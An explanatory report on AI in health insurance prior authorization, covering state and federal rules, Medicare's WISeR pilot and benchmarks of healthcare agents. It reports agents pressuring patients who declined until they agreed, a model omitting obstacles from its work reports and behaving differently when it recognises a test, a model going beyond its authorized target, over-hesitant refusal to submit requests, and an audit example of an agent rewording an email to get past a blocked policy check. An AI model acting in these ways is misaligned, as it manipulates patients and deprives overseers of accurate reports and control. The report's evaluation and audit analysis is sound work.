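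### Whether a clinician's decision is enough

Insurance Thought Leadership predicts that the industry will settle on a division in which AI gathers evidence and approves requests that meet the guidelines, while a board-certified clinician "owns every denial". This gives the patient's doctor someone to argue with and prevents automated refusals that no clinician has considered. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor took action against a large claims administrator that had allegedly refused claims in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need. The case ended in a settlement with a fund for the people affected. The process didn't necessarily involve AI, but a rule that a clinician must consider every refusal would have prohibited it.

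The rule is weaker when the clinician depends on software for the facts. A physician with a few minutes for the MRI request will probably read a summary instead of the whole chart. If the payer's summary leaves out the eight weeks of physiotherapy, as the clinic's form could, she would refuse the scan in good faith. Mello and colleagues warn that AI summaries can also give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer, and that insurers may press them to follow the software's recommendation. Patients have raised similar concerns in lawsuits against UnitedHealthcare, over an algorithm, and Cigna, over denials that doctors allegedly signed in bulk.

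Sorting requests affects how physicians review them, even when the software makes no recommendation. Suppose a payer gets 1,000 requests, its software approves 800, and the other 200 go to physicians. Of these, 120 fail the criteria and 80 meet them in some way the software didn't recognise. The physicians soon learn that most of the requests they see should be refused. If they refuse all 200, 40 percent of the refusals are wrong, but the payer can still truthfully report that it approved 80 percent of requests and that a clinician made every refusal.

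The rule doesn't cover delay, because no clinician is required while a request is undecided. If the payer's software asks for a physiotherapy note that the clinic has already sent, the woman's knee stays locked just as it would after a refusal, but she has no decision to appeal. A payer's approval rate wouldn't show these delays either. They would be visible only if the payer also reported how long requests had waited.

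Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assess complex requests without an AI summary and recommendation to deny. This would keep AI summaries from influencing reviewers, but reviewers would also lose help with long records. A tired physician reading 300 pages of notes can also miss a relevant detail, such as a course of physiotherapy. An insurer could keep some of that help by letting software find relevant passages and link to the originals, while hiding any recommendation until the physician has reached her own view.

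### What federal and state rules require

Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare coverage, face the most explicit federal rules. Under rules in effect since January 2024, they may use AI in coverage decisions but must judge medical necessity on each person's circumstances, and a physician or other suitable professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In November 2024 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed requiring plans to provide services equitably whether a human or an automated system was involved, but the final rule of April 2025 omitted this requirement.

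The table compares the main rules as Kansas Legislative Research Department and KFF summarise them.

| Rule | What it requires | What software can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage regulations | Individual assessment; a qualified professional reviews medical-necessity refusals | Approve, prepare the evidence and recommend a refusal |
| Medicaid managed care regulations | "An individual" with suitable expertise decides to deny services | Anything short of that decision; the regulations don't mention AI |
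| California SB 1120, in force January 2025 | A licensed clinician makes final medical-necessity decisions; AI can't be the sole means to deny, delay or modify care | Contribute to a refusal that a clinician makes |
| Arizona HB 2175, in force July 2026 | A health care provider independently reviews a claim or request before the insurer denies it | Approve, and sort requests before the review |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care; insurers disclose its use | Contribute to a refusal alongside other evidence |
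| Texas SB 815 | AI can't make adverse medical-necessity decisions | Administrative support and fraud detection |
| Maryland HB 820 | AI tools take account of the patient's history and circumstances and stay open to audit | Support reviews that meet those conditions |

Several of these laws bar insurers from using AI as the "sole" basis for a refusal, so an insurer can argue that it complied if a physician glanced at the AI's recommendation and agreed. Arizona's requirement for an independent review is stricter, provided regulators check that the reviewer looked at more than the software's summary. Texas goes further by banning AI from adverse decisions, but regulators will have to decide whether using AI to select the evidence counts as administrative support. California's and Nebraska's laws have the advantage of covering delays as well as refusals.

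Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make any refusal based on medical necessity, and Utah requires insurers to tell patients and providers that they use AI. California and Texas let regulators inspect the tools. Inspection could be more useful to patients than a notice, since few patients could judge an algorithm from a sentence in a letter. By April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on the insurance commissioners' model bulletin.

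The largest gap in state protections is in self-funded plans, in which an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to run the plan. Many large employers use these plans, which cover most American workers who get insurance through a job. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law, generally exempts self-funded plans from state insurance rules, and KFF expects that it would also override state AI laws on claims review. Two workers in Arizona could therefore have cards from the same insurer, but the state's law might protect only the one whose employer bought insurance.

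ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when a plan uses AI. Employees could argue that an employer failed in its duty to monitor its vendor, but they have had little success so far with such suits over health plans.

Another gap is that most state AI laws focus on decisions about "medical necessity" and don't necessarily cover claims refused because the plan excludes the service or the clinic used the wrong code. Software can misapply an exclusion as easily as it can misread a chart. The state rules may also not last, since the Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. The proposal would keep general consumer protections, but KFF considers it an open question whether the insurance rules would survive.

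### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has seldom required them to get permission first. Less than 1 percent of Medicare Part B spending on outpatient and doctors' services required prior authorization in 2023, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. On 1 January 2026, CMS launched a six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS hired a technology company in each state to review requests with the help of AI.

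The trial began with 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse. They include steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, keyhole surgery for knee arthritis and, in some of the states, skin substitutes. Emergency and inpatient-only services are exempt. Financial Express reports KFF's estimate that WISeR services cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion nationwide in 2024, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes.

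A doctor can ask a contractor for approval before treating a patient, or treat first and have the same contractor review the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives contractors three days for a normal request and two for an urgent one. CMS wants them to approve requests automatically where possible, but a clinician must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and ask to speak to the contractor's clinician.

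A formal appeal comes later and carries a financial risk. Mondaq's *New WISeR Model Aims to Leverage AI Technology to Reduce Costs* explains that the provider must deliver the service without approval, wait for Medicare to refuse the claim, and then appeal. Before delivering the service, the provider must give the patient a notice that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't afford to risk the bill has to rely on resubmission.

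### How WISeR pays its contractors

CMS pays contractors for refusals, not approvals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment for a refused request by taking Medicare's average spending on the service in that region, then applying a discount, the contractor's payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of its decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for records in March, puts the contractors' share of the savings at up to 20 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

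A contractor paid the full 20 percent would earn $1,000 for refusing a $5,000 procedure. According to a reporting guide that EFF found among the records, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent, so a contractor with poor scores would still earn at least $900 for the same refusal.

CMS has stronger safeguards than the quality adjustment. If a doctor gets a refusal overturned on resubmission or appeal, CMS doesn't pay the contractor for that refusal and takes back any money it has already paid. It pays only once per patient for each service, and the contractor bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can remove a contractor for inaccuracy.

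These safeguards work best when the doctor persists. If doctors got 60 percent of a contractor's wrongful refusals overturned and abandoned the rest, the contractor would still earn $1,000 on each abandoned case, an average of $400 per wrongful refusal before its own costs. CMS could recover that money only through an audit, and it would have to find the error in a file nobody had complained about.

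None of this proves that contractors deny requests in order to make money. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each procedure, which gives some of them a reason to do too many, and CMS designed WISeR to counter that. But CMS could have paid contractors for accurate reviews, whatever the outcome. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid the cost of their reviews, not a share of the savings.

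### WISeR's first months

EFF published about 1,000 pages of CMS records in September 2026. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 further pages on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. These include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against insurers' practices, reported approval rates for two states in *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* and *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The evidence below for Oklahoma is one patient's account from CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

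| State | Contractor | What happened in early 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | CMS learned by 27 February that no decision letters had gone out | Hanson |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days | Hanson |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | The portal missed its January opening and then an extended deadline of 5 February | Hanson |
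| Oklahoma | Humata Health | A cattle farmer spent 10 hours on the road to get one spinal injection | CBS News |
| Texas | Cohere Health | About 62% of requests won approval on the first try | HEALTH CARE un-covered |
| Washington | Virtix Health | 47% of decisions through 30 March were approvals | HEALTH CARE un-covered |

Cohere says its technology only automates approvals and is never used to deny care. That can be true even though 38 percent of Texas requests failed on the first try, because clinicians make the refusals. A patient can therefore learn little about her chances of approval from the company's statement.

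The low approval rates don't prove that refusals were wrongful. CMS chose these services because it thought doctors overused them, and some first requests probably lacked documents that a second one supplied. But in March, CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" in Washington. It later required a corrective action plan because Virtix had missed the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

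The evidence of delay is stronger. One request in the records EFF obtained went unanswered for 83 days. According to Hanson, a Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals in April found that approval alone took four to eight weeks, whereas patients used to have the whole procedure within about two weeks. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, Fu reports that doctors at the University of Washington described longer waits, "blanket denials" and patients in pain.

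Ohio had delays even though its contractor, Innovaccer, planned to approve all requests automatically at first. About a month before launch, the company told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would do this until it was. Yet in March, an Ohio provider complained of waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that providers must put on claims, and an approval is of little use to a patient until the clinic receives it in a usable form.

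The contractors mostly blamed the rushed start. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog, while Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. CMS's letters show that having a clinician review refusals did not protect against unsent letters or a portal that didn't open. As Hanson points out, the CMS letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

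### What happened to the number of procedures

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first independent results in *JAMA* in October. They compared the change in the six WISeR states with the change elsewhere, using 2024 and 2025 as the baseline and January to June 2026 as the trial period. Relative to the baseline, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other WISeR services fell by 19.5 percent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026).

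TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* also reports that the researchers found no significant change in services that didn't need approval. This makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop, since a general fall in medical care would have affected those services too. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the missing procedures were wasteful or necessary. Some may only have been delayed, because a patient who waited eight weeks for approval in May would have had her injection after the study ended.

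The results also can't show what AI contributed. They come from comparing states with new prior authorization to states without it, and human reviewers alone might have produced the same drop. To isolate the effect of AI, CMS would have to assign similar requests at random to reviewers with and without the software, then compare their errors, speed and cost.

WISeR could soon end or grow. Congress's temporary funding law expires on 11 December, and a House committee has approved a bill that would bar spending on the programme. A CMS planning document from June 2025 lists services the agency might add, including cancer treatment and MRI scans. Some of these services would require faster decisions than the contractors managed in early 2026.

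### When both sides use agents

Mello and colleagues describe insurers' and providers' adoption of these tools as an "AI arms race". Patent filings by subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group cover software that writes a request, approves or denies it, appeals the denial and reviews the appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered acknowledges that the filings don't show that anyone has used such software.

The argument that agents will raise costs is that making each step cheaper leads clinics and payers to take more steps. Suppose a payer refuses 100 of a clinic's requests in a year, and the clinic's staff have time to appeal 10. An agent that drafts an appeal in minutes lets the clinic contest all 100. The payer now has ten times as many appeals and buys its own agent to handle them. Because that agent can read long records cheaply, the payer may also ask for more documents at the start or require approval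 for more services. Both sides then spend more on software and the staff who supervise it, without changing the care patients receive.

That argument doesn't separate administrative costs from the cost of care. If half of the 90 refusals that the clinic used to accept were wrong, agents would get 45 more patients the care their plan covers. The payer would spend more on care, but it already owed that money, so only the extra paperwork is waste.

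Software trained on past disputes could leave patients worse off. An appeal tool may learn that a certain insurer rarely reverses its refusals of knee scans and advise the clinic not to appeal. The insurer then faces fewer appeals because it rarely reverses its decisions, which Mello and colleagues identify as a perverse incentive to keep refusing. Insurers' software can entrench the same pattern if its developer treats every past refusal as correct.

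The opposing argument is that agents could prevent most disputes if both sides worked from the same criteria. Some vendors already sell payers and providers tools that share a record format and decision rules. Federal regulations will soon require some plans to exchange prior authorization data through programming interfaces. The clinic's agent could check the criteria while the doctor writes the order and tell her that the payer requires six weeks of physiotherapy first. She could then attach the record of that treatment or prescribe it, and the payer would get a request it could approve at once.

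This works best for criteria that can be checked against a document, such as the date of an X-ray. It works less well for a requirement like "failed conservative treatment", on which two honest clinicians could disagree. A clinic's agent could also learn to choose words that satisfy the rule, and the payer might respond by tightening it. Another risk is that OpenAI and other developers now supply both clinics and insurers. If both sides use the same model and it misreads a physiotherapy note, neither is in a position to notice the error.

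Exempting reliable doctors would save more than automating their requests. CMS plans a "gold card" that would exempt WISeR providers from most reviews if their requests nearly always meet the criteria. Neither side would need an agent for those doctors, though CMS would have to keep checking that their practice hadn't changed after the exemption.

There is not yet enough evidence to say which effect will be larger. Mello and colleagues say concrete evidence on the tools' use and effectiveness is scarce, and KFF leaves open how they will affect total costs. Shared criteria seem likely to make simple requests cheaper, but they don't change what a payer gains from refusing a disputed one. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, new CMS rules require payers to publish their decision times and their rates of denial, appeal and reversal. Those figures could reveal a payer that refuses too many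 requests, but researchers would also need to know what both sides spend on software and staff to tell whether agents had saved any money.

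## How reliably agents finish whole tasks

Agents can make prior authorization cheaper only if they finish requests correctly, because somebody has to find and redo the ones they get wrong. An agent might open the right chart, copy the diagnosis and fill in every field on the payer's form, but forget to attach the physiotherapy notes. It has done most of the steps correctly, but the patient still doesn't get her knee scan. Researchers and developers report both the share of steps an agent gets right and the share of whole tasks it finishes, and the first number is usually much higher.

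### From steps to tasks

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and failures are independent (one failure does not change the chance of another), it completes all n steps with probability p^n. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would finish about 60 percent of ten-step tasks and 36 percent of twenty-step tasks.

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for computer-use agents in healthcare administration. It divides 135 tasks into 1,698 subtasks, an average of about 12.6 per task. To compare the formula with real results, the table applies it to three of the paper's results, using 12.6 steps per task.

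| Agent | Subtasks passed | Tasks predicted if failures were independent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's computer-use software | 82.8% | 9% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's computer-use software | 78.4% | 5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a text version of the screen | 89.7% | 25% | 51.9% |

All three agents did much better than the formula predicts, partly because tasks differ in length. If half the tasks had 5 subtasks and half had 20, an agent that passed 82.8 percent of subtasks would finish 39 percent of the short tasks and 2 percent of the long ones. It would finish 21 percent overall, although the average length would hardly change.

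Errors also cluster. An agent that makes 100 errors across 100 ten-step tasks gets 90 percent of steps right. It finishes none of the tasks if each contains one error, but finishes 90 if all the errors fall in the other ten.

Errors cluster in office work because later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that never downloads the physiotherapy notes can't attach them to the form, so one mistake counts as two failed steps. Clustering also explains why Claude Opus 4.6 passed fewer subtasks than GPT-5.4 but finished more tasks. In the tasks each model failed, Claude missed roughly a third of the subtasks and GPT-5.4 roughly a quarter. A failed task with fewer missed subtasks isn't necessarily better for a clinic, since an employee will probably notice five empty fields on a form but may not notice a single wrong code.

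### What HealthAdminBench tests

Researchers from Stanford and the company Kinetic Systems based the benchmark on more than 100 hours of observing administrative work. They built four imitation websites: an EHR modelled on Epic's, two payer portals and a fax system. Sixty tasks concern prior authorization, 60 concern denied claims, and 15 concern orders for home medical equipment. In an easy authorization task, the agent checks whether a referral needs approval and records the answer. In a hard one, it collects the codes and documents from the chart, submits the payer's form and records the authorization in the EHR.

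Software checks 1,177 of the subtasks by inspecting the websites after the agent has finished. GPT-5.4 judges the other 521, which involve free text such as notes and appeal letters. An agent passes a task only if it passes every subtask. This standard is fair for a submission that one omission can invalidate, but it also means an agent can fail a task because one note lacks detail.

The judge's mistakes also compound. Human reviewers agreed with it in 112 of 120 comparisons, but a judge that wrongly failed 7 percent of good answers would fail a perfect agent on nearly a quarter of tasks, because each task has about four judged subtasks. The real error rate on good answers seems lower, since agents given step-by-step instructions for each task scored above 90 percent, according to Steel.dev's benchmark leaderboard. The researchers used such instructions to check that the tasks were possible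 and to produce training examples, but left them out of the main results.

Without those instructions, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's computer-use software, completed 49 of the 135 tasks, or 36.3 percent. It finished 11 of the 15 equipment orders, 38.3 percent of the authorization tasks and 25 percent of the denial tasks. It passed 96.5 percent of the subtasks that required finding information, but only 70.7 percent of those that required a final action, such as submitting a form, and 61.3 percent of those that required clinical reasoning, such as noticing that a diagnosis didn't match the procedure.

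### Why agents failed, and when they should have stopped

Bedi and colleagues reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's attempts and found that three problems caused most of the errors. The payer's portal often turned out to require something the agent hadn't collected from the EHR, and the agent rarely went back for it. The agent avoided downloading and uploading files. It also lost details from earlier pages because it could see only its most recent steps and often failed to write down what it would need later. Any of these problems could leave the eight weeks of physiotherapy off the MRI form.

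In some tasks, the agent should leave the order unfinished. In one, a patient needs a feeding pump and her payer requires a face-to-face evaluation from the last six months, but the one in her chart is about ten months old. The agent should leave the order on the worklist, send no fax, and write a note saying that her doctor must see her again.

The researchers count failing to stop in such cases among the key ways administrative agents go wrong, but the headline score doesn't separate it from other failures. An agent that faxes the expired evaluation, sending the supplier an invalid order, fails one task. An agent that correctly holds the order but omits a detail from its note also fails one task, even though it has only left a colleague with a question.

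### How much the test conditions matter

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8 percent of tasks when it worked from screenshots with the researchers' standard software, and 36.3 percent when it used Anthropic's software instead. With the standard software and a text list of every button and field on the page, it completed 51.9 percent. Real portals seldom provide such a clean list, so that result is hard to reproduce in a hospital. General guidance on how to use each portal, which a deployer can provide, also raised the scores.

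Training on similar tasks also helped. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen 3.5, on 100 of the tasks and tested it on the other 35. It completed 40 percent of them, up from about 17 percent before training. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 by about 14 percentage points, though in a test this small that lead is only about five tasks. The test also used the same four websites as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar portal.

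By June 2026, Steel.dev listed two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, at 51.9 percent each. Anthropic ran these tests itself, once per model, using its own copy of the benchmark and written guidance for each portal. Opus 4.8 judged the free-text answers, including its own. Anthropic warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with the published ones. Its results suggest that agents could finish about half of these tasks by mid-2026 under favourable conditions.

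### OpenAI's results of November 2026

When OpenAI launched its healthcare computer-use agents on 16 November, it published results on their performance, safety and cost. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.3 percent on administrative work. This score and the 36.3 percent from seven months earlier are not enough to conclude that agents went from finishing a third of tasks to finishing nearly all of them.

The comparison is valid only if both numbers count whole tasks. Developers often score agents against a rubric, a list of points that good work should meet, and report the share of points earned, which is closer to a subtask rate. If GPT-6 Astra passed 94.3 percent of subtasks on HealthAdminBench and failures were independent, it would finish about 48 percent of tasks. That figure would probably be higher if failures clustered in the same tasks. With independent failures, it would have to pass about 99.5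 percent of subtasks to finish 94.3 percent of whole tasks.

Until OpenAI's scoring rules make clear what the 94.3 percent measures, a hospital should read it as a share of points and ask how many tasks the agent finished without an error. OpenAI's results on general office software are another reason for caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes. It would be surprising if Astra almost never failed a healthcare task while still struggling with general ones, unless the healthcare tasks were easier or OpenAI had prepared it for them.

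OpenAI also ran the clinical test of 325 tasks in which independent reviewers rated 99 percent of the model's work safe. If they rated whole tasks, about three were unsafe. At that rate, a health system that gave the agent 10,000 similar tasks could expect about 100 unsafe results. If they rated single actions, about 10 percent of ten-action tasks would include at least one unsafe action, assuming errors are independent. A safety rating also doesn't show that the agent finished the job, since an agent that stops early may do nothing dangerous.

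The percentage was almost the same in an earlier OpenAI test of a different kind of work, in which physicians called 99.1 percent of ChatGPT's responses safe across 4,363 ratings. ChatGPT had access to patients' records, and the 27 uses tested included medication reviews and handoff summaries. The responses were for a clinician to read, so they don't show how safely an agent acts.

### A test with rules and handoffs

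*χ-Bench*, also written CHI-Bench (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, May 2026), is a harder benchmark. It simulates 20 healthcare applications, which agents operate through 87 MCP tools instead of a screen. The agents have a handbook of 1,290 documents, developed with staff at Johns Hopkins Medicine, that covers workflows, medical guidelines and insurance rules. In 25 of the 75 tasks, the agent requests authorization on behalf of a provider, and in another 25 it reviews authorization requests on behalf of a payer. In the remaining 25, it acts as a nurse care manager who contacts a patient, assesses the patient's needs and writes a care plan. The agent can't take back work it has submitted or handed to the next role.

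The researchers tested 30 combinations of models and agent software, giving each three attempts at every task. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, succeeded in 28.0 percent of its attempts. When a different AI model judged the same attempts, the figure fell to 21.8 percent. The agents received structured data, so misread screenshots can't explain the low scores.

Chen and colleagues sorted 5,886 failed attempts by cause. In 35.4 percent, the agent made a poor clinical or procedural judgment, often despite having the right evidence. In 23.3 percent, it never took a required final step, and in 13.2 percent it broke a policy, mostly by misreading the text. Invented facts caused only 0.8 percent of failures. A hospital that checks an agent's work mainly for made-up information would therefore miss most of these failures.

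In 337 attempts, a patient declined to join a care programme and the agent kept reframing or widening the offer until she agreed. These attempts were among the failures, but a dashboard that counted enrolments would have recorded them as completed work.

Without its role instructions, GPT-5.5's score on payer reviews fell from 32.0 to 17.3 percent. But more instructions didn't always help. On authorization requests, it did slightly better with neither the role instructions nor the medical library than with only one of them. When it had only one, it kept checking and then refused to submit if it was uncertain.

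The 28.0 percent figure isn't an estimate of how an agent would do on a clinic's ordinary requests. The researchers generated 523 tasks and kept 75 long ones. They used another Claude model to write much of the case material and had no strong human baseline. Actava AI, which led the work and hosts the benchmark, has a commercial interest in how hospitals judge general-purpose agents. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra. But the researchers ran every task three times, so the benchmark provides more information than a single success rate.

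### Whether an agent can do it again

A clinic needs to know whether an agent that handles a case correctly once will do so again. Chen and colleagues measured this by counting the tasks each agent passed on all three attempts. No agent reached 20 percent of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 18.7 percent, and its results varied greatly by type of work.

| Claude Opus 4.6, 25 tasks of each type | Average attempt | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three times |
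|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting authorization | 18.7% | 24% | 12% |
| Reviewing requests for a payer | 41.3% | 44% | 40% |
| Managing care | 24.0% | 48% | 4% |

On payer reviews, the agent passed ten tasks every time, passed one some of the time and failed 14 every time. That is a poor score, but a manager could still use the agent by finding out which cases it handles well and sending the rest to staff. In care management, it passed 12 tasks at least once but only one every time. Sorting the cases wouldn't help much there, because the agent could pass a case on one attempt and fail it on another.

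A vendor's demonstration can overstate an agent's reliability. If the vendor runs each care-management task three times and shows only the best attempt, the agent appears to succeed on 48 percent of tasks. A patient gets only one attempt, and attempts succeeded 24 percent of the time on average.

### Long queues and two agents

Staff usually have other cases open while they work on one, so Chen and colleagues gave agents all 25 tasks of one type in a single session. GPT-5.5 and a newer Claude model, Opus 4.7, finished an average of 3.8 percent of tasks across the three types of work. They opened many cases and saved partial work. In the sessions the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once, with details of different patients in the same working memory.

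Running out of memory doesn't fully explain this. GPT-5.5 had to compress its history several times during the authorization sessions, but Claude had room for everything and finished a similar number of cases. A deployer can avoid much of the problem by starting a new session for each patient, which also makes it less likely that one patient's details end up in another's form. The sessions would still need to share a queue so that two of them don't submit the same request.

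The researchers also connected a provider's agent to a payer's agent, both running GPT-5.5, on 23 authorization tasks. The provider's agent alone passed 30.4 percent of the tasks, but both sides passed in none of them. In 18 tasks, the payer's side never completed the medical director's decision. Five tasks required a peer-to-peer call between doctors, but the agents never requested one.

Some of that fall is expected because both sides have to pass. If each side passed about 30 percent of the time and their failures were independent, both would pass on about 9 percent of tasks, or two of the 23. The observed result of zero isn't far from two in a sample this small. The test doesn't support the idea that agents on both sides could settle requests by themselves, but it is too small to show that connecting them makes each one worse.

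### What simulations leave out

The websites in HealthAdminBench have no security codes, tests that the user is human, or session timeouts, and their layout never changes. A real payer can redesign its portal overnight or start asking for a new document, and an agent that worked before the change may then fail. The benchmark's patients are also invented, so their charts probably lack some of the oddities of real ones, such as a sideways scan of another hospital's letter.

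Simulations can also underestimate how well agents would perform at work. The agents in HealthAdminBench had a fixed limit on steps and no colleague to ask. In a clinic, an agent could set aside a difficult request and leave a question for the authorization clerk, who might answer in a minute. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for a partly finished task that an employee could complete quickly.

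A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety report, the blogger thezvi writes that the company found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model on which its healthcare agents launched. Deployers therefore have reason to compare test results with a sample of the agent's real work, especially after moving to a new model, though the finding doesn't mean that the healthcare scores are false.

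### What a deployer needs to measure

Suppose a clinic tries two agents on the same 1,000 MRI requests. Each agent should submit 900 of them and hold the other 100 because a document is missing or out of date. The first agent submits 840 of the valid requests correctly and holds the other 60. It holds 98 of the invalid requests and submits two. The second agent submits all 900 valid requests correctly, but holds only 60 of the invalid ones and submits 40.

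The second agent does better on the usual measure, handling 96 percent of requests correctly against the first agent's 93.8 percent. But it also took 40 commit actions that it shouldn't have taken, while the first agent took two. The first agent's main drawback is that an employee has to finish 60 extra requests. The clinic might still prefer the second agent if a bad submission only brings a quick rejection, but it would want the first if a bad submission leads to a scan of the wrong knee or sends one patient's records to another's insurer.

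A deployer needs to count harmful commit actions separately from mistakes in unsent drafts, because the harm from a draft depends on how often reviewers catch its mistakes. It also needs to grade the harmful commit actions by how much damage they do. As in Utah's prescribing pilots, a small test can miss rare harm. To be 95 percent confident that an agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, a clinic would need to see about 3,000 tasks in a row without one. HealthAdminBench has only 135 tasks, and CHI-Bench has 75.

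The deployer also needs two figures on refusals: the share of invalid requests that the agent holds, and the share of valid requests that it holds by mistake. Either is misleading alone, since an agent that holds every request scores perfectly on the first. A related OpenAI test measures whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra never did so, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards. That is a large improvement on OpenAI's own test, but the test only measures whether an agent stays within its authority. An agent that does so can still submit an expired evaluation through the correct form.

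To measure repeatability, the clinic can give the agent the same cases several times on a copy of its systems and count the cases it gets right every time. The test should include cases the agent ought to hold, because an agent that holds a case twice and submits it the third time can't be relied on to hold it. Employees should do some of the same cases so the clinic can tell whether the agent does worse than the current process.

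The clinic shouldn't rely on the agent's own account for any of these measures. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on its work, according to thezvi. An agent that couldn't upload the physiotherapy notes might report only that it had submitted the MRI request, and the clinic would have to open the payer's portal to see that the attachment was missing.

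## Audit trails for agents' actions

An audit trail is the stored record of who or what took which action, when, on which data and under whose authority. It lets a clinic check an agent's work without relying on the agent's own account. Hospitals already keep such records, partly to catch staff who open charts they have no reason to see. An agent's trail has to cover more, because a reviewer may need to know how the agent put a form together as well as which charts it opened.

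### What a reviewer needs to find out

If the MRI request goes wrong, the reviewer needs to know which agent submitted the form and which versions of its software and model were running. She also needs to know whether the agent was acting for the clinic or the patient, whose permission it used, what it read, and which rule allowed it to submit the form. She then has to find out whether the payer received the form and who approved it.

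Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, reduce such questions to five: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Their example of missing context is an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second version. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the email was routine or an attempt to get around the block.

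A single missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the clinic requires an employee to approve every form before the agent submits it, but the log has no field for approvals. An auditor can't tell from the log whether anyone approved a given form. Nian and colleagues call such a case "undecidable", and adding more entries without that field would not help. A clinic should therefore write its rules first and then make sure the log has the fields needed to check each one.

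Detailed logging doesn't have to slow an agent down much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, software that checked each action before it ran and kept a protected record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The tests covered agents in general, not healthcare products, and the figure doesn't include the cost of storing the records for years.

### What HIPAA requires

HIPAA's Security Rule sets the American requirement for logs in 45 CFR 164.312(b). Clinics, payers and their vendors must have "mechanisms that record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic patient information, according to eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, the government's online text of the regulation. A clinic that stores logs nobody reads has therefore met only half of the requirement. The same section limits access to people "or software programs" with access rights, so the rule already allows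 for software as a user.

The rule doesn't specify what a log must contain or how often anyone must review it. *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), confirms that each organisation makes those choices based on its own risk analysis and technical capabilities. The typical logs it describes cover sign-ins, the devices people used, and the records they opened, edited or deleted. A clinic could keep all of these and still have no record of which model filled in a form or what instructions the model was given.

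The proposed *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (Federal Register, 2025) would be stricter. It would require organisations to record all activity in the relevant systems as it happens, test their audit controls at least once every 12 months, and verify the identity of "technology assets" that seek access, as well as people. The relevant systems would include those that hold no patient records but could put such records at risk, which might include the virtual desktop on which an agent works. But the proposal concerns security, and a clinic could comply without recording why an agent chose one diagnosis code over another.

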